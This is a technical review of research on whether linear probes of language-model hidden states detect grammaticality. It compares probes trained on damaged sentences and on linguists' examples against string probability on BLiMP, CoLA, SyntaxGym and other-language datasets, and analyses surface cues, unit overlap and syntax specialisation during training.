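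Some damaged sentences are still grammatical. Wang and colleagues checked how many by having Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, judge 5,000 originals and 5,000 damaged sentences. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged ones. The two figures add up to 100%, perhaps because the model was choosing the better sentence of each pair. If so, they are weaker evidence of how many damaged sentences the model would accept if it judged each one alone.

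Wang and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer of six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the layer whose probe did best on damaged sentences outside the training set, so the human-made tests did not affect the training or the choice of layer.

Those tests were BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym. CoLA has 10,657 example sentences, mostly from linguistics books and articles. SyntaxGym has groups of matched sentences, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know". The comparison is with each model's string probability, averaged over tokens so that long sentences aren't at a disadvantage. The ranges below cover the 95% intervals for all six models:

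| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe has a higher AUC than string probability in every case, though on SyntaxGym the two intervals for OLMo-3-7B overlap. On BLiMP, the probe leads by 0.10 to 0.21 in AUC. Its lead on pairs ranges from about one point for OLMo-3-7B to 13 for Gemma-2-9B. One would expect a large lead in AUC if a sentence's message affects the probe's score less than it affects string probability.

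The lead on pairs may be partly due to a weak baseline. Warstadt and colleagues used the probability of the whole sentence, without averaging over tokens, and got 81.5% of BLiMP's pairs right with GPT-2, which is older and smaller than any of these six models. Averaging can favour a wrong verb form just because it splits into more tokens, as Michaelov and Arnett found with "admires". Wang and colleagues chose averaging because it performed better than summing, but its advantage may be smaller on pairs, where the two sentences are nearly the same length.

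The probes were also more accurate on every test than the models' own answers. Each prompt gave a few examples and asked whether a sentence was acceptable, and the model answered "Yes" or "No". The two smallest models' answers were close to chance on BLiMP.

### Which errors does the probe recognise?

The next table gives percentage accuracy on BLiMP's pairs, except in the last column. The string probability and probe figures are averages over the six models. The 5-gram model is the one Warstadt and colleagues tested on BLiMP.

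| Category | Ungrammatical example | 5-gram model | String probability | Probe | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chairs | 70 | 92 | 97 | 0.92 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle | 80 | 93 | 97 | 0.89 |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted herself | 48 | 99 | 95 | 0.84 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 60 | 83 | 93 | 0.82 |
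| Argument structure | Rose wasn't boasting Mark | 72 | 70 | 83 | 0.78 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has ever tipped over | 46 | 70 | 88 | 0.77 |
| Control and raising | There was unable to be a fish escaping | 69 | 78 | 83 | 0.73 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew that many waiters find | 60 | 73 | 81 | 0.71 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped himself | 64 | 79 | 81 | 0.70 |
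| Island effects | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57 | 69 | 76 | 0.70 |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 37 | 85 | 75 | 0.66 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys | 54 | 70 | 75 | 0.65 |

On subject-verb agreement, the probe's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for string probability. On island effects, which concern the phrases that a question word can't be moved out of, the probe's AUC was only 0.63 to 0.73. Quantifiers and ellipsis were about as hard as islands. The probe's AUC was at least as high as string probability's in every category and every model. But when sentences were compared in pairs, string probability did better on anaphor agreement and ellipsis in all six models.

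The agreement result is the most useful for judging the objection to training on scrambled sentences, that a probe can detect scrambling from unusual word pairs. BLiMP's agreement category has six sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In four of them, the verb comes straight after the subject, so an odd word pair ("casseroles disgusts") is enough to reveal the error. The other two have an attractor between the subject and the verb, as in "A sketch of lights don't appear", where "lights don't" is an ordinary word pair. A detector of rare word pairs should do worse than chance on these two sets.

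Wang and colleagues report only an average for the whole category, but that is enough to work out a minimum for the sets with attractors. Let $a$ be a probe's average accuracy over the six sets. If it got every pair right in the four easy sets, its average on the other two would be

$$\frac{6a-4}{2}=3a-2$$

Any mistakes on the easy sets would make this higher. For OLMo-3-7B, $a$ is 0.88, so the probe got at least 64% of the attractor pairs right. For Gemma-2-2B, $a$ is 0.97 and the minimum is 91%. The minimums for the other four models are between 73% and 85%. (The published averages are rounded, so these could be off by a point or two.)

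That rules out word pairs as the whole explanation. Random damage occasionally produces an agreement error, as when deleting "key to the" from "the key to the cabinets is lost" leaves "the cabinets is lost". But a probe would learn about neighbouring words from an error like this, which would mislead it about attractors. The probe also can't have learned to reverse the number of the nearest noun, as a probe trained only on attractors can. The attractor pairs don't show how the model finds the subject, though, because the subject is the first noun in both sets.

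Negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", need a suitable context, for example a negation. "No truck has ever tipped" is grammatical, but "The truck has ever tipped" is not. The 5-gram model got just under half of these pairs right, while the probe got 88%.

Other results fit the suspicion about local cues better. The probe did best on determiner-noun agreement and irregular forms, where the clue is usually one or two words away, and the 5-gram model also scored well above its average there. Across the twelve categories, the two systems' accuracies correlate at about 0.4, but with so few categories, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive.

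### Is it plausibility?

Damaging a sentence also harms its meaning, so the probe might have learned to detect nonsense. Wang and colleagues tested this on three sets of paired grammatical sentences, one more plausible than the other, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was substantially worse than string probability at picking out the more plausible sentence.

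This is reassuring, since a probe that had mainly learned plausibility should have done well. However, an actor winning a battle is only mildly odd compared with "Democratization Analysts constructed agreed", one of the damaged training sentences. The probe could be insensitive to mild oddity and still rely on the severe oddity of sentences like that one. Grammatical nonsense like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would be a harder test, particularly if the probe had to rank it above plausible sentences that contain an agreement error.

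### Damaged English and other languages

Wang and colleagues also applied the English-trained probes to six other languages without retraining them. They left out the OLMo models, which know little besides English. Each cell gives string probability first and the probe second, as AUC unless the row says "pairs":

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
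| Swedish | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| Dutch, pairs | 75% / 69% | 84% / 77% | 82% / 73% | 86% / 84% |
| Italian | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.70 |
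| Chinese | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
| Chinese, pairs | 59% / 63% | 65% / 69% | 61% / 73% | 62% / 75% |

English word pairs can't help much with Japanese or Chinese, so the probe must be using something the models represent similarly across languages. The scores are modest, though, and the baseline, string probability, is easy to beat on Russian. It scores below 0.5 there, which means the unacceptable sentences tend to be more probable than the acceptable ones.

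The highest score in the table, 0.83 on Swedish, is little evidence of how well the probe recognises real errors, because the probe was trained on damaged English sentences and tested on damaged Swedish ones. The Swedish sentences come from the ScaLA dataset, which Nielsen built by deleting one word or swapping two neighbouring words (*ScandEval*, 2023). Nielsen was more careful than Wang and colleagues about which words to remove. He ruled out adjectives, for instance, because the Danish sentence "Den røde bil er stor" ("The red car is big") is still grammatical without "røde".

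Damage also seems easier to spot than the mistakes people make. For *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) put common errors into Danish sentences, such as confusing "ligge" ("lie") with "lægge" ("lay"). Language models scored 6.04% lower on average on these than on ScaLA's Danish sentences, and for some models the gap reached 14.55%. The scores are for the models' own judgments, without a probe. Running the English-trained probes on both Danish datasets would show how much the Swedish result depends on damage.

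On Dutch pairs, string probability beats the probe by 2 to 9 points for all four models, although the probe has the higher AUC. Barmina and colleagues report that a language model wrote 90% of the pairs in this dataset, which might make the correct versions unusually probable to other language models. Alternatively, the English-trained direction may fit Dutch less well. Neither explanation is very satisfying, because the probe beats string probability on Chinese pairs, and Chinese is much less like English than Dutch is.

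Probes trained on one of the other languages transferred poorly. With Llama-3.2-1B, their AUC on the remaining five was between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because English dominates the models' training text. But their English probe was trained on damaged sentences, and most of the others on minimal pairs or linguists' examples, so the comparison changes both the language and the kind of error. The Swedish probe, also trained on damaged sentences, had the best average of the six, though only by about 0.02. Training a probe on Dutch or Chinese sentences damaged in the same way as the English ones would separate the two explanations.

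### Could the signal be surprise?

The attractor pairs rule out a probe that only detects rare word pairs, but not one that detects any word the model finds improbable. A model that predicts "doesn't" after "A sketch of lights" should assign "don't" a low probability. If its hidden states encode that a word was improbable, a probe could learn to detect this from damaged sentences and then use it to detect agreement errors. The model would need some information about agreement to assign "don't" a low probability, but the probe wouldn't have found a representation of grammaticality as such.

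Wang and colleagues argue against this partly because the probe's scores are not closely related to string probability. The rank correlations were 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. But a pure surprise detector could produce correlations just as low. Suppose half the sentences contain an error that costs $c$ nats, and log probabilities otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A score that measured only the surprise at the error would have a correlation with the sentence's log probability, ignoring the sign, of

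$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma^2}}$$

With the invented values $c=3$ and $\sigma=8$, this is 0.18. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations on BLiMP were 0.18 to 0.25. Most of the variation in string probability comes from the message, so any measure that responds mainly to the error will not track string probability closely.

The hidden states do contain information about string probability. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on undamaged sentences to predict the average log probability per token, and tested them on the three English benchmarks. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.68 from the last token alone, and 0.55 to 0.73 when they predicted the running average at each token. This removes one doubt about the case against scrambled sentences, which was whether the last hidden state still reflects how probable the earlier words were.

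A grammaticality probe could therefore use string probability, but it may not. Giving the probe the log probability as an extra input brought no consistent improvement, either because the probe already had the information or because the information didn't help. A more direct control is to train the probe on data in which the ungrammatical sentences are more probable than the grammatical ones. Li and Kim did this with probes trained on linguists' contrasts, and accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points, but nobody appears to have tried it with damaged sentences.

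### Why does transfer work better in the other direction?

Wang and colleagues also trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on the damaged text. The AUC was 0.97 or 0.98 for every model, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for probes trained on damaged text and tested on BLiMP. So what the probes learn from BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also separates intact text from damaged text almost perfectly.

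One possible reason for the asymmetry is that damage changes the hidden state in more ways than a subtle error does. Here is an invented example. An error in BLiMP moves the hidden state by 1.41 standard deviations in one direction. Damage moves it twice as far in that direction, and equally far in a second direction, at right angles to the first, that BLiMP's errors don't affect. A probe trained on BLiMP would learn the first direction, and a probe trained on damage would learn the diagonal between the two. If the classes follow bell curves with equal spread, a shift of $d$ standard deviations along the probe's direction gives an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$:

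| Trained on | Tested on | Shift along the probe's direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | BLiMP | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| BLiMP | Damage | 2.83 | 0.98 |
| Damage | Damage | 4.00 | 0.998 |
| Damage | BLiMP | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The two transfer scores match the real ones. In this example, half of what the damage-trained probe learned is unrelated to BLiMP's errors and could be odd word pairs or lost meaning. The shared direction could be grammaticality or surprise, and we can't tell which from the scores.

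Locating the signal also doesn't show whether it reflects grammar or surprise. Wang and colleagues searched the hidden states of all layers for the most useful individual numbers, and probes restricted to about ten of them still worked well on BLiMP. Probes using ten random numbers did worse but still beat chance, so the signal is widely spread, though a few numbers carry more of it. A signal for surprise could be spread in the same way.

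### What the paper leaves out

The paper has no results by type of damage, no baseline trained on n-gram statistics, and no results for untrained models.

The types of damage could easily teach a probe different things. Wang and colleagues drew the inserted words from a list containing each word in the corpus once, so a rare name like "Krenz" was as likely as "the". A probe could detect many of these insertions by spotting a rare word. Shuffling keeps the same words, and deletion adds none. If a probe trained only on shuffled sentences did as well on agreement as one trained on all the types of damage, that would directly answer the worry about scrambled sentences. If most of the transfer came from deletions, which sometimes remove a verb's subject or object, scrambling would have little to do with the result.

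Testing the probe on untrained models would show how much it can learn by itself from nearly 80,000 training sentences. The lack of this test seems less serious. A probe on random hidden states might pick up some common words and word pairs, but it's hard to see how that would help with attractors or with Chinese.

The n-gram baseline matters more. The table's 5-gram model is useful because it does so badly on agreement, anaphors and negative polarity items, but it only adds up word probabilities and was not trained to detect damage. A fairer baseline would be the same kind of logistic classifier, trained on the same damaged sentences with n-gram features such as the least probable word sequence in each one. It would probably still fail on attractors, but it might score much closer to the probe on determiner-noun agreement and irregular forms. In that case, the probe's two best scores would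 be weak evidence that it recognises grammatical errors.

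## Which grammatical phenomena can a linear probe detect?

Training a probe on linguists' examples avoids the worry that it only recognises damaged text. Li and Kim did this with 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their training sentences came from LI-Adger, a collection of 4,066 good and bad examples from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook. They fitted a mass-mean probe to the last layer's representation of each sentence's last token, and tested it on each of BLiMP's 67 sets.

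The probe succeeded on the fewest sets, 9 (13.4%), in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on the most, 63 (94.0%), in Qwen3-14B. It succeeded on at least 27 sets in every other model, and generally on more in larger models.

A probe counts as successful if it does at least 5% better than one trained on shuffled labels and the difference is significant. This is a low bar, since a probe can meet it by classifying roughly 55% of the sentences correctly. In five of the strongest models, the successful probes for English had an average accuracy of 66.6%.

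We can compare this with the probes trained on damaged text by again assuming that the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, $d$ standard deviations apart. If the probe's cutoff is halfway between them, its accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$. An accuracy of 66.6% gives $d\approx0.86$ and, by the earlier formula, an AUC of about 0.73, within the 0.71 to 0.79 that Wang and colleagues got on BLiMP. But the 66.6% excludes the sets on which the probe failed, so the mass-mean probes are probably somewhat weaker, as expected, since Li and Kim chose a very simple probe and didn't search for the best layer.

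A badly placed cutoff can also lower accuracy even when the probe ranks sentences well. When Li and Kim compared the two sentences of each pair instead of using a cutoff, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of string probability to 6.9 points above it, depending on the model. The probe did relatively better in larger models. It scored higher than string probability in nearly every model on some sets, and lower in nearly every model on others.

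### The token before the error

For 40 of the 67 sets, BLiMP marks the word at which the bad sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained separate probes on the token just before this word, on the word itself and on the end of the sentence. A grammaticality probe should find nothing before the error, and accuracy there was within three points of the shuffled-label probes' accuracy in every case. At the other two positions, the probes found a signal in all 25 models.

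This control mainly checks for mistakes in the procedure. "These dogs like" and "These dogs likes" are identical up to the verb, so a left-to-right model computes the same hidden states for "dogs" in both, and any probe of those states must score 50% on the pair. The control can reveal more when the sentences already differ, as in "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". But Li and Kim first subtract each token's average hidden state, which removes much of the difference between "those" and "that".

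### Improbable sentences and implausible ones

To separate grammaticality from string probability, Li and Kim trained probes on the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied only on string probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should then do worse than chance on ordinary test sets. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points, and for some models it rose. Training on the opposite selection, which made probability a helpful cue, changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded before still succeeded.

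They tested the effect of plausibility with SCaMP, another English benchmark, which has a plausible and an implausible version of each contrast. Every implausible sentence breaks a verb's restrictions on meaning, as "The idea drank the chair" would. The probes learned from plausible sentences and then had to tell grammatical implausible sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their accuracy was 1.06 points lower on average than on plausible sentences, and 4.34 points lower in the model with the largest drop. About 90% of the successful probes still succeeded on implausible sentences.

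Subtracting the averages may make this result look better than it is. If Li and Kim computed a separate average for each set, subtracting it would remove anything that all the sentences in that set share, including implausibility.

They also trained probes on 26 sets of sentences that differ in properties other than grammar, including factual truth, the plausibility of an event and how easy a sentence is to picture. Probes for grammar succeeded on these sets in 11.2% of cases, and probes for these properties succeeded on grammar in 11.5%. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on another in 55.9% of cases. So the grammar probes pick up something besides grammar, and most of this overlap comes from a few of the 26 sets.

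To test how much the probes depend on this, Li and Kim removed the part of each grammar probe's direction that lay along the direction for another property, much as Lasri and colleagues had removed number from BERT's hidden states. They tried both the average of all 26 directions and the single direction most similar to the grammar probe's. Neither changed accuracy much, except in smaller models. When they removed the average of 26 directions taken from other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance. This confirms that the method can remove a signal and suggests that probes for different grammatical contrasts rely largely on one shared direction. But plausibility could involve several directions, and each adjustment removes only one.

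The possibility that the probe detects surprising words is harder to rule out, because most of the variation in a sentence's total probability has other causes. The implausible sentences are better evidence against this explanation, since even the grammatical ones contain a word that fits badly, though the ungrammatical ones may contain more such words.

### From "ever" to verb endings

A surface cue that works in one BLiMP set should rarely work in all the others. Li and Kim therefore trained a probe on each of the 40 sets with a marked error and tested it on all 40, which gives 1,600 combinations per model. For example, a probe trained on sentences with "ever" might have to recognise wrong verb endings.

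In Llama-3.1-8B, 94.38% of the 1,600 combinations of training and test sets succeeded when the probe read the end of the sentence. Only 212 combinations pair sets from the same category, so at least 93.5% of the combinations across categories succeeded. Each set was the test set 40 times and only 90 combinations failed, so at most two sets can have gone undetected by every probe. In Pythia-14m, only 125 combinations succeeded.

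Probes still did better on their own category, by 6.6% on average at the end of the sentence and 14.0% at the error itself. Similar sentence lengths and shared vocabulary explain part of this, but the broad transfer remained after Li and Kim adjusted for both. Successful probes were more accurate at the error than at the end of the sentence, but fewer combinations succeeded, so the signal there seems stronger and more specific to the type of error.

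The choice of sets limits what we can conclude from this transfer. Sixteen of the 40 sets test agreement, seven test words such as "ever", and six test which noun a reflexive can refer to. They include only three of BLiMP's eight island sets and none of its sets on filler-gap dependencies (the link between a question word and the gap it leaves) or ellipsis. Li and Kim also found contrasts that remain undetected across models, and they leave the reason open.

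The signal extends to other languages. In the five strong models, successful probes trained and tested within German, French, Russian, Hebrew or Mandarin had an average accuracy of 61.4%. Probes trained on English succeeded almost as often on these languages in the Llama models, but much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

### Where neighbouring words are enough

The 5-gram model of Warstadt and colleagues shows which BLiMP sets contain strong local cues. Its average accuracy for a category hides most of these cues, because its accuracy can differ greatly between sets in the same category. The table gives its accuracy on two contrasting sets from each category, with the grammatical version first.

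| Category | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 86%: "those horses" / "that horses" | 53%: "these gray books" / "this gray books" |
| Subject-verb agreement | 88%: "The woman cleans" / "The women cleans" | 22%: "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" / "suffers" |
| Argument structure | 91%: "toured that art gallery" / "coped that art gallery" | 51%: "Aaron breaks the glass" / "Aaron appeared the glass" |
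| Binding | 100%: "she sounded" / "herself sounded" | 40%: "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "who criticized Karen" |
| Negative polarity items | 93%: "had not ever lied" / "had really ever lied" | 1%: "Should Monica ever grin?" / "Monica should ever grin" |
| Islands | 96%: "David would cure what snake?" / "What would David cure snake?" | 32%: "What lights could Spain sell and…" / "What could Spain sell lights and…" |
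| Filler-gap dependencies | 83%: "that many organizations have alarmed Chad" / "who many organizations…" | 18%: "who most men sound like" / "that most men sound like" |

When the 5-gram model's score on a set is far from 50% in either direction, a probe trained on that set could succeed by using a local cue. The model got only 1% of the questions about Monica right, so choosing the less probable sentence would get 99% right, and a probe could learn to do the same. Counting both directions, a local cue identifies the right sentence in at least 80% of pairs in 24 of the 67 sets. In four of these, the 5-gram model gives the wrong sentence the higher probability in at least 80% of pairs.

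Testing on other sets removes much of this danger, because a reversed cue that helps in one set will hurt in another. In four filler-gap sets, for example, the 5-gram model usually preferred "that" to a question word, which was right in two sets and wrong in the other two. It averaged about 50% over the four.

A set with a score near 50% may still contain surface cues. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that BLiMP's template-generated sentences often have little structural variety, so a probe could still learn a simple rule about word positions like those described earlier.

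### Do different phenomena share the same units?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found that, for the most part, the same units do not respond to all grammatical phenomena, even if one direction separates good sentences from bad ones across many of them. A unit is one of the numbers in a hidden state. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they compared each unit's size at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they kept the 1% of units with the largest statistical difference.

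The results were stable. The units identified from the two halves of a set's sentence pairs overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the set. The overlap expected by chance was 1%, and a control that labelled grammatical sentences at random also gave 1%.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the units across sets:

| Category | Overlap between its sets | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
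| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Argument structure | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Binding | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Islands | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Irregular forms | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The units for the three kinds of agreement also overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for categories outside agreement. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models and that the models have no general-purpose units for syntax.

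One of their controls makes the conclusion about agreement less secure. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, so that only the meaning changed, and looked for units that responded. These units had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. They point out that this is a little below the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is also well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

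The evidence that the models use these units is also mixed. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But when Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the units to an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for these units and 5.8 for random ones. The effect of setting them to zero also varied between models, from under one point in DeepSeek to 21 in Gemma.

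Two grammatical phenomena can affect different units most strongly and still share a direction. Suppose a model has 4,000 units, every grammatical error changes all of them by 0.1, and each of two phenomena also changes 40 units of its own by a further 1. The top 1% of units for the two phenomena don't overlap, but the directions of change have a cosine similarity of 0.55 because the small changes add up over thousands of units. A probe trained on one phenomenon could then work on the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the top units can miss signals spread across many units.

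Their results may also help explain why some contrasts go undetected. The units they found for verb and determiner agreement were mostly near the end of the model, while those for negative polarity items, islands and filler-gap dependencies were mostly near the beginning. Li and Kim probed only the last layer, which may make agreement easier to detect than the other phenomena.

### When does the specialisation appear?

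Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, followed small GPT-2 and Pythia models through training. For each minimal pair, they subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's average hidden state from the grammatical one's. They then measured how similar these differences were within a phenomenon $p$ and across phenomena:

$$\text{SSI}_p=\text{average cosine within }p\;-\;\text{average cosine between }p\text{ and the rest}$$

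The index is zero if all phenomena share the same direction, so it measures only what is specific to each. In GPT-2, it was near zero for the first 2 million tokens of training and then rose gradually. Ellipsis became distinct first, mainly in the lower layers. Argument structure followed in the middle layers, and determiner-noun agreement developed more slowly and peaked in the upper layers. The average increase over training was only about 0.02, on a scale where identical differences have a cosine of 1.

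Two GPT-2 models with different random starting weights had very similar profiles across layers but shared only 1.5% of their most specialised neurons. Duan and colleagues also report that such models converge after a critical period, at about 16 million tokens. But in their own statistics, the difference between the two models was larger after that point than before it (0.19 against −0.02 on a normalised scale), which contradicts this claim.

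Duan and colleagues' most worrying result for probing is that two kinds of ordinary classifier, trained on the hidden states, did no better on fully trained models than on untrained ones. They suggest that such classifiers can rely on shallow cues. Li and Kim report no test on untrained models, though it is hard to see what shallow cue in an untrained model's hidden states would work for both "ever" and verb endings.

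### How good is the evidence for each phenomenon?

The contrasts in the third column are BLiMP pairs on which the main surface cue fails or gives little help.

| Phenomenon | Main surface cue | A contrast that resists it | Evidence that probes detect grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A rare word pair, or the number of the nearest noun | "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" / "don't appear" | Strong |
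| Reflexives | The gender or number of the nearest noun | "actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" / "herself" | Fairly strong for matching, moderate for choosing the right noun |
| Negative polarity items | The presence of "ever", or a negative word nearby | "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever…" / "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever…" | Moderate |
| Argument structure | The choice of verb and its usual neighbours | "Aaron breaks the glass" / "Aaron appeared the glass" | Moderate to weak |
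| Filler-gap dependencies | A preference for "that", or a verb with no object | "who most men sound like" / "that most men sound like" | Weak |
| Islands | Odd word order and sentence complexity | "What could Alan discover he has run around?" / "discover who has run around?" | Weak |

Subject-verb agreement has the best support, from several kinds of evidence. Probes trained on damaged text recognised agreement errors even when the verb matched an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs in number from the subject. Changing the model's representation of the subject's number also changes the verb it predicts. The evidence is weaker for errors such as "The women cleans", in which the mismatched words are adjacent.

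In simple reflexive sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves", the 5-gram model scored at chance, so a probe's success there can't come from short word sequences. But the sentence has only one noun that the reflexive could match. Two other sets add a second noun. The reflexive must match the first noun in "actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" and the nearest noun in "Mark imagines Erin might admire herself", so a probe that did well on both sets could not be choosing the noun by position alone. Both are among the 40 sets in Li and Kim's comparison, but the overall success rates don't give the probes' accuracy on these two.

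For negative polarity items, the main evidence is transfer from probes trained on other categories. Testing those probes on the seven sets with words like "ever" gives 231 combinations. At least 141 of these succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B, even if all 90 of the model's failures were among them. A probe trained on agreement can't have learned that "ever" usually signals an error, or that "not" often comes just before it. But it could still have learned a general response to words that fit badly.

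Argument structure is difficult to test because the rules vary from verb to verb. "Toured" takes an object and "coped" doesn't, so the acceptable and unacceptable sentences must use different verbs, and a rare word pair is often enough to identify the error. Some of the sets also test meaning more than grammar, for example by contrasting "respected by some waitresses" with "respected by some picture". Li and Kim classify these separately. A better test would use the same verb in both a permitted and a forbidden pattern.

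On filler-gap dependencies, Qwen3-14B's probe must have succeeded on at least three of the seven sets, since it failed on only four sets in all of BLiMP. This is weak evidence because the threshold for success is low. Warstadt and colleagues treat these sets as a cautionary example. Their language models mostly rejected "who" without a gap, but even GPT-2 scored only 56% when the error was "that" with a gap. A model that had learned the relation between filler and gap should have done well on both.

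By the same count, the probe succeeded on at least four of the eight island sets. Human judgments don't always match BLiMP's labels on islands. Individual judges chose the intended sentence only 61% of the time for "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" and its partner. Moving a question word a long way also makes a sentence harder to process, whether or not the word leaves an island. Warstadt and colleagues therefore recommend varying the island and the movement separately, which BLiMP's pairs don't do.

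## How finely must test sentences be built?

Test sentences for grammar range from words in random order to pairs that differ in a single word ending. The table shows six kinds of change to the sentence "The nurse near the doctors thanks the pilot when the plane lands", ordered from coarse to fine.

| Change | Result | What stays constant | Surface cue that survives | What a good score could support |
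|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | lands the near pilot thanks the when plane doctors the the nurse | The words and the length | Odd word pairs throughout | Hidden states carry some information about order |
| Local shuffle | The nurse near the doctors pilot the when thanks the plane lands | Also the order outside the window | Several odd pairs | The model registers damage to part of a sentence |
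| Adjacent swap | The nurse near the doctors the thanks pilot when the plane lands | Nearly all the order | Up to three odd pairs | The model registers a local misfit |
| Displaced phrase | The nurse thanks the near the doctors pilot when the plane lands | The order inside the phrase | Odd pairs at the phrase's old and new edges | The model registers where phrases can go |
| Exchanged arguments | The pilot near the doctors thanks the nurse when the plane lands | The words, the length and usually the grammaticality | Each noun's position and usual role | The model represents who does what |
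| One word ending | The nurse near the doctors thank the pilot when the plane lands | Everything except the ending | The number of the nearest or first noun, and how common each verb form is | The model relates the verb to its subject |

A good score supports the claim in the last column only if the surviving cue can't explain the score. The order is also approximate, because moving a phrase of any length breaks up three pairs of adjacent words, no more than swapping two words does. Moving a phrase can also leave the sentence grammatical, as in "When the plane lands, the nurse near the doctors thanks the pilot", so somebody has to check the results.

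Swapping two singular or two plural nouns usually leaves a sentence grammatical, so the probe has to identify each noun's role rather than judge grammaticality. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes identified the subject, verb and object from a single list of numbers for the whole sentence, nearly perfectly in all but one case. The probes chose among 77 nouns and five verbs after training on 23,717 sentences, 80% of the 29,645 possible combinations. Each noun therefore presumably appeared as both subject and object, so its meaning didn't reveal its role. But if every sentence had the same form, the subject was always the first noun, and a probe could have identified it by position.

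### Damage in three sizes

*Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) compares three levels of damage to word order in English, Swedish and Russian. It uses 10,000 sentence pairs for each language and level, each pairing an intact sentence with a damaged version. The smallest change reorders a phrase of two to four words ("He did not go school to yesterday"). The next moves whole clauses ("That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her"), and the largest shuffles all the words.

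They extracted parse trees from two multilingual models, M-BERT and M-BART, without training a probe. They used two methods. One treats the attention weights between words as the strengths of possible links. The other masks words and measures how much each one affects the model's prediction of another. For both, an algorithm then finds the strongest tree, starting from the correct root. They compared the attachment scores of the intact and damaged sentences.

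Reordering a phrase or moving a clause had little or no effect on the trees, while shuffling all the words made them clearly worse. In one Swedish example, reordering a phrase left the tree's score unchanged at 86%. In one English example, a full shuffle lowered the score by 33 points. The models' estimates of sentence probability were more sensitive. They fell as the damage grew, and fell much more for moved clauses than for reordered phrases.

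One might conclude that the models barely notice fine changes to syntax, but the trees are a poor test of that. Moving a clause leaves the links inside it unchanged, so a model with perfect syntax should still find most of them. A system that links related words would find them too. And the trees weren't good to begin with. These are the lowest and highest attachment scores for M-BERT with the masking method:

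| Damage | Tokens per sentence (English, Swedish, Russian) | English | Swedish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase reordered | 12.9, 13.4, 10.9 | 36–44% | 37–46% | 42–52% |
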